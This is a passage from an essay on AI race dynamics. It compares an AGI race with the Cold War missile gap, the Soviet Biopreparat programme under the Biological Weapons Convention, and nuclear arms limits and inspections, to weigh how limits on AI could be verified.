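That problem applies to AGI almost unchanged. American officials can't rule out a hidden Chinese project, so they will never slow down if they insist on certainty first. The reasons for racing can also change. OpenAI's founders were worried about Google, and the company later cited China. Unlike the Manhattan Project, AI companies also have profits to protect. But their employees can speak much more freely than Rotblat could, as Coxon did when he left Anthropic.

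### The missile gap

After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, many Americans feared that the Soviets would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States. In 1958, US intelligence analysts thought the Soviets could have 500 by about 1962. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960.

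After American satellites photographed the Soviet Union, analysts lowered their estimate of its current force in September 1961 to between 10 and 25 launchers. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear war planning at RAND, later wrote that the true number was four, when the United States had about 40 missiles. According to Haydn Belfield's *Are you really in a race?* (2022), the Soviet Union had decided against a large missile build-up in 1958, so the Americans had been racing a country that wasn't racing them.

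The United States nevertheless deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and by the early 1970s the Soviet Union had overtaken it in land-based missiles. Soviet leaders might have built theirs anyway, especially after backing down in the Cuban missile crisis, but American fear of a Soviet lead that did not yet exist probably helped to bring that lead about.

Belfield uses the fears of a missile gap and a German atomic bomb as warnings for AI. Both cases are famous partly because the fears were wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how often such fears are wrong. American analysts have also underestimated a rival. The historian Houghton recounts that they expected the first Soviet atomic bomb no earlier than 1953, almost four years after the Soviet Union tested one. A government that doesn't know how far along its rival is should therefore put a high value on finding out.

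Mistaken fears may be harder to correct with AGI, and so could last longer, because satellites can count missiles but can't measure AI capabilities. However, Chinese companies release many of their models, which gives American analysts far more to examine than their predecessors had in 1958. Budget interests may also have distorted the estimates of Soviet strength, as they can with estimates of AI. The US Air Force, which would operate the new missiles, gave higher estimates than the Army and Navy did.

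### The Biological Weapons Convention

The United States gave up biological weapons on its own in 1969. Three years later, it joined the Soviet Union and other countries in signing the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons. The convention does not provide for inspections. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

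Soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organization that employed thousands of people to develop biological weapons. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and the weapons programme continued for more than a decade. The West learned its true size only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

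The lack of inspections hurt trust on both sides. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. American restraint did little to reassure them because they had no way to check it.

Of the four cases, biological weapons are the closest to AGI in how hard cheating is to detect. The same equipment can make vaccines or weapons, just as the same chips can run a chatbot or train a dangerous model. In 2001, the United States rejected a proposed inspection system, arguing that it would expose commercial and defence secrets without reliably catching cheats. AI companies could make the same objection to inspections of their models.

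But Soviet cheating did the United States little harm, because it could still deter an attack with nuclear weapons and saw no need to restart its own biological weapons programme. If a secret AGI project could give a country lasting dominance, its rivals could not safely tolerate similar cheating.

Sverdlovsk is also a reason to doubt that governments will stop once their own people get hurt. An AI catastrophe might kill far more than the sixty people who died there, but a government that can hide the cause of an accident is under much less pressure to change course.

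### Nuclear limits that held

Coe and Dalton (2023) write that only the major powers between the world wars and the superpowers early in the Cold War tried to limit their armed forces as a whole. The United States and the Soviet Union had more success limiting particular nuclear weapons.

In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of missile launchers. Silos are large, fixed and easy to count, so each country could check on the other by satellite. The freeze held, but it did not limit warheads. A Minuteman III with three warheads counted as one launcher, so both countries kept competing by putting more warheads on each missile. For AI, the nearest equivalents to silos are large data centres and the advanced chips inside them. A limit on computing power would probably push developers in a similar way towards better algorithms, which satellites cannot detect.

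Later agreements added inspectors. Under a 1987 treaty, the superpowers destroyed 2,692 missiles and let each other's inspectors confirm it. New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each and allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. An inspector could count the warheads on a missile while covers hid their design. Inspecting an AI company would require much closer access, because inspectors would have to know what the chips were computing. A developer can also copy a finished model to another site in hours, without building another factory.

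Rough parity helped as well. In 1964, when the United States was far ahead, President Johnson proposed freezing the number of missiles and bombers, and the Soviet Union refused because a freeze would have kept it behind. It accepted a freeze in 1972, after it had caught up. China could have the same objection to Amodei's plan.

This seems to conflict with Roussel and colleagues' model, in which the race is most dangerous when the two sides are nearly level. The two cases differ in how much a small lead is worth, which is also why Aschenbrenner thinks an AI treaty would fail. Hiding 50 extra warheads under New START would have added only about 3% to a country's permitted force. Parity gives each side more reason to cheat if a few months' lead in AGI is decisive, but if it isn't, the nuclear experience is much more encouraging.

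Nuclear weapons also belonged to governments, which lost no sales by giving some up. A limit on AGI would cost private developers and their investors money, and they would lobby against it or ask for exemptions.

The danger that AGI poses to its own builder could make agreement easier. Fallout from nuclear tests drifted over the countries that carried them out, and public alarm helped bring about the 1963 ban on testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Fallout is easy to detect, so no government could explain it away as the Soviet Union explained away the anthrax outbreak. Underground tests were harder to detect and the two sides couldn't agree on inspections, so those tests continued for decades.

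The nuclear limits lasted for years but were not permanent. The United States abandoned the 1987 treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of breaking it, and New START expired in February 2026, three years after Russia suspended its participation. Warheads don't become safer with time, but AI safety research could catch up while a limit is in place, so a limit on AI might not have to last as long.
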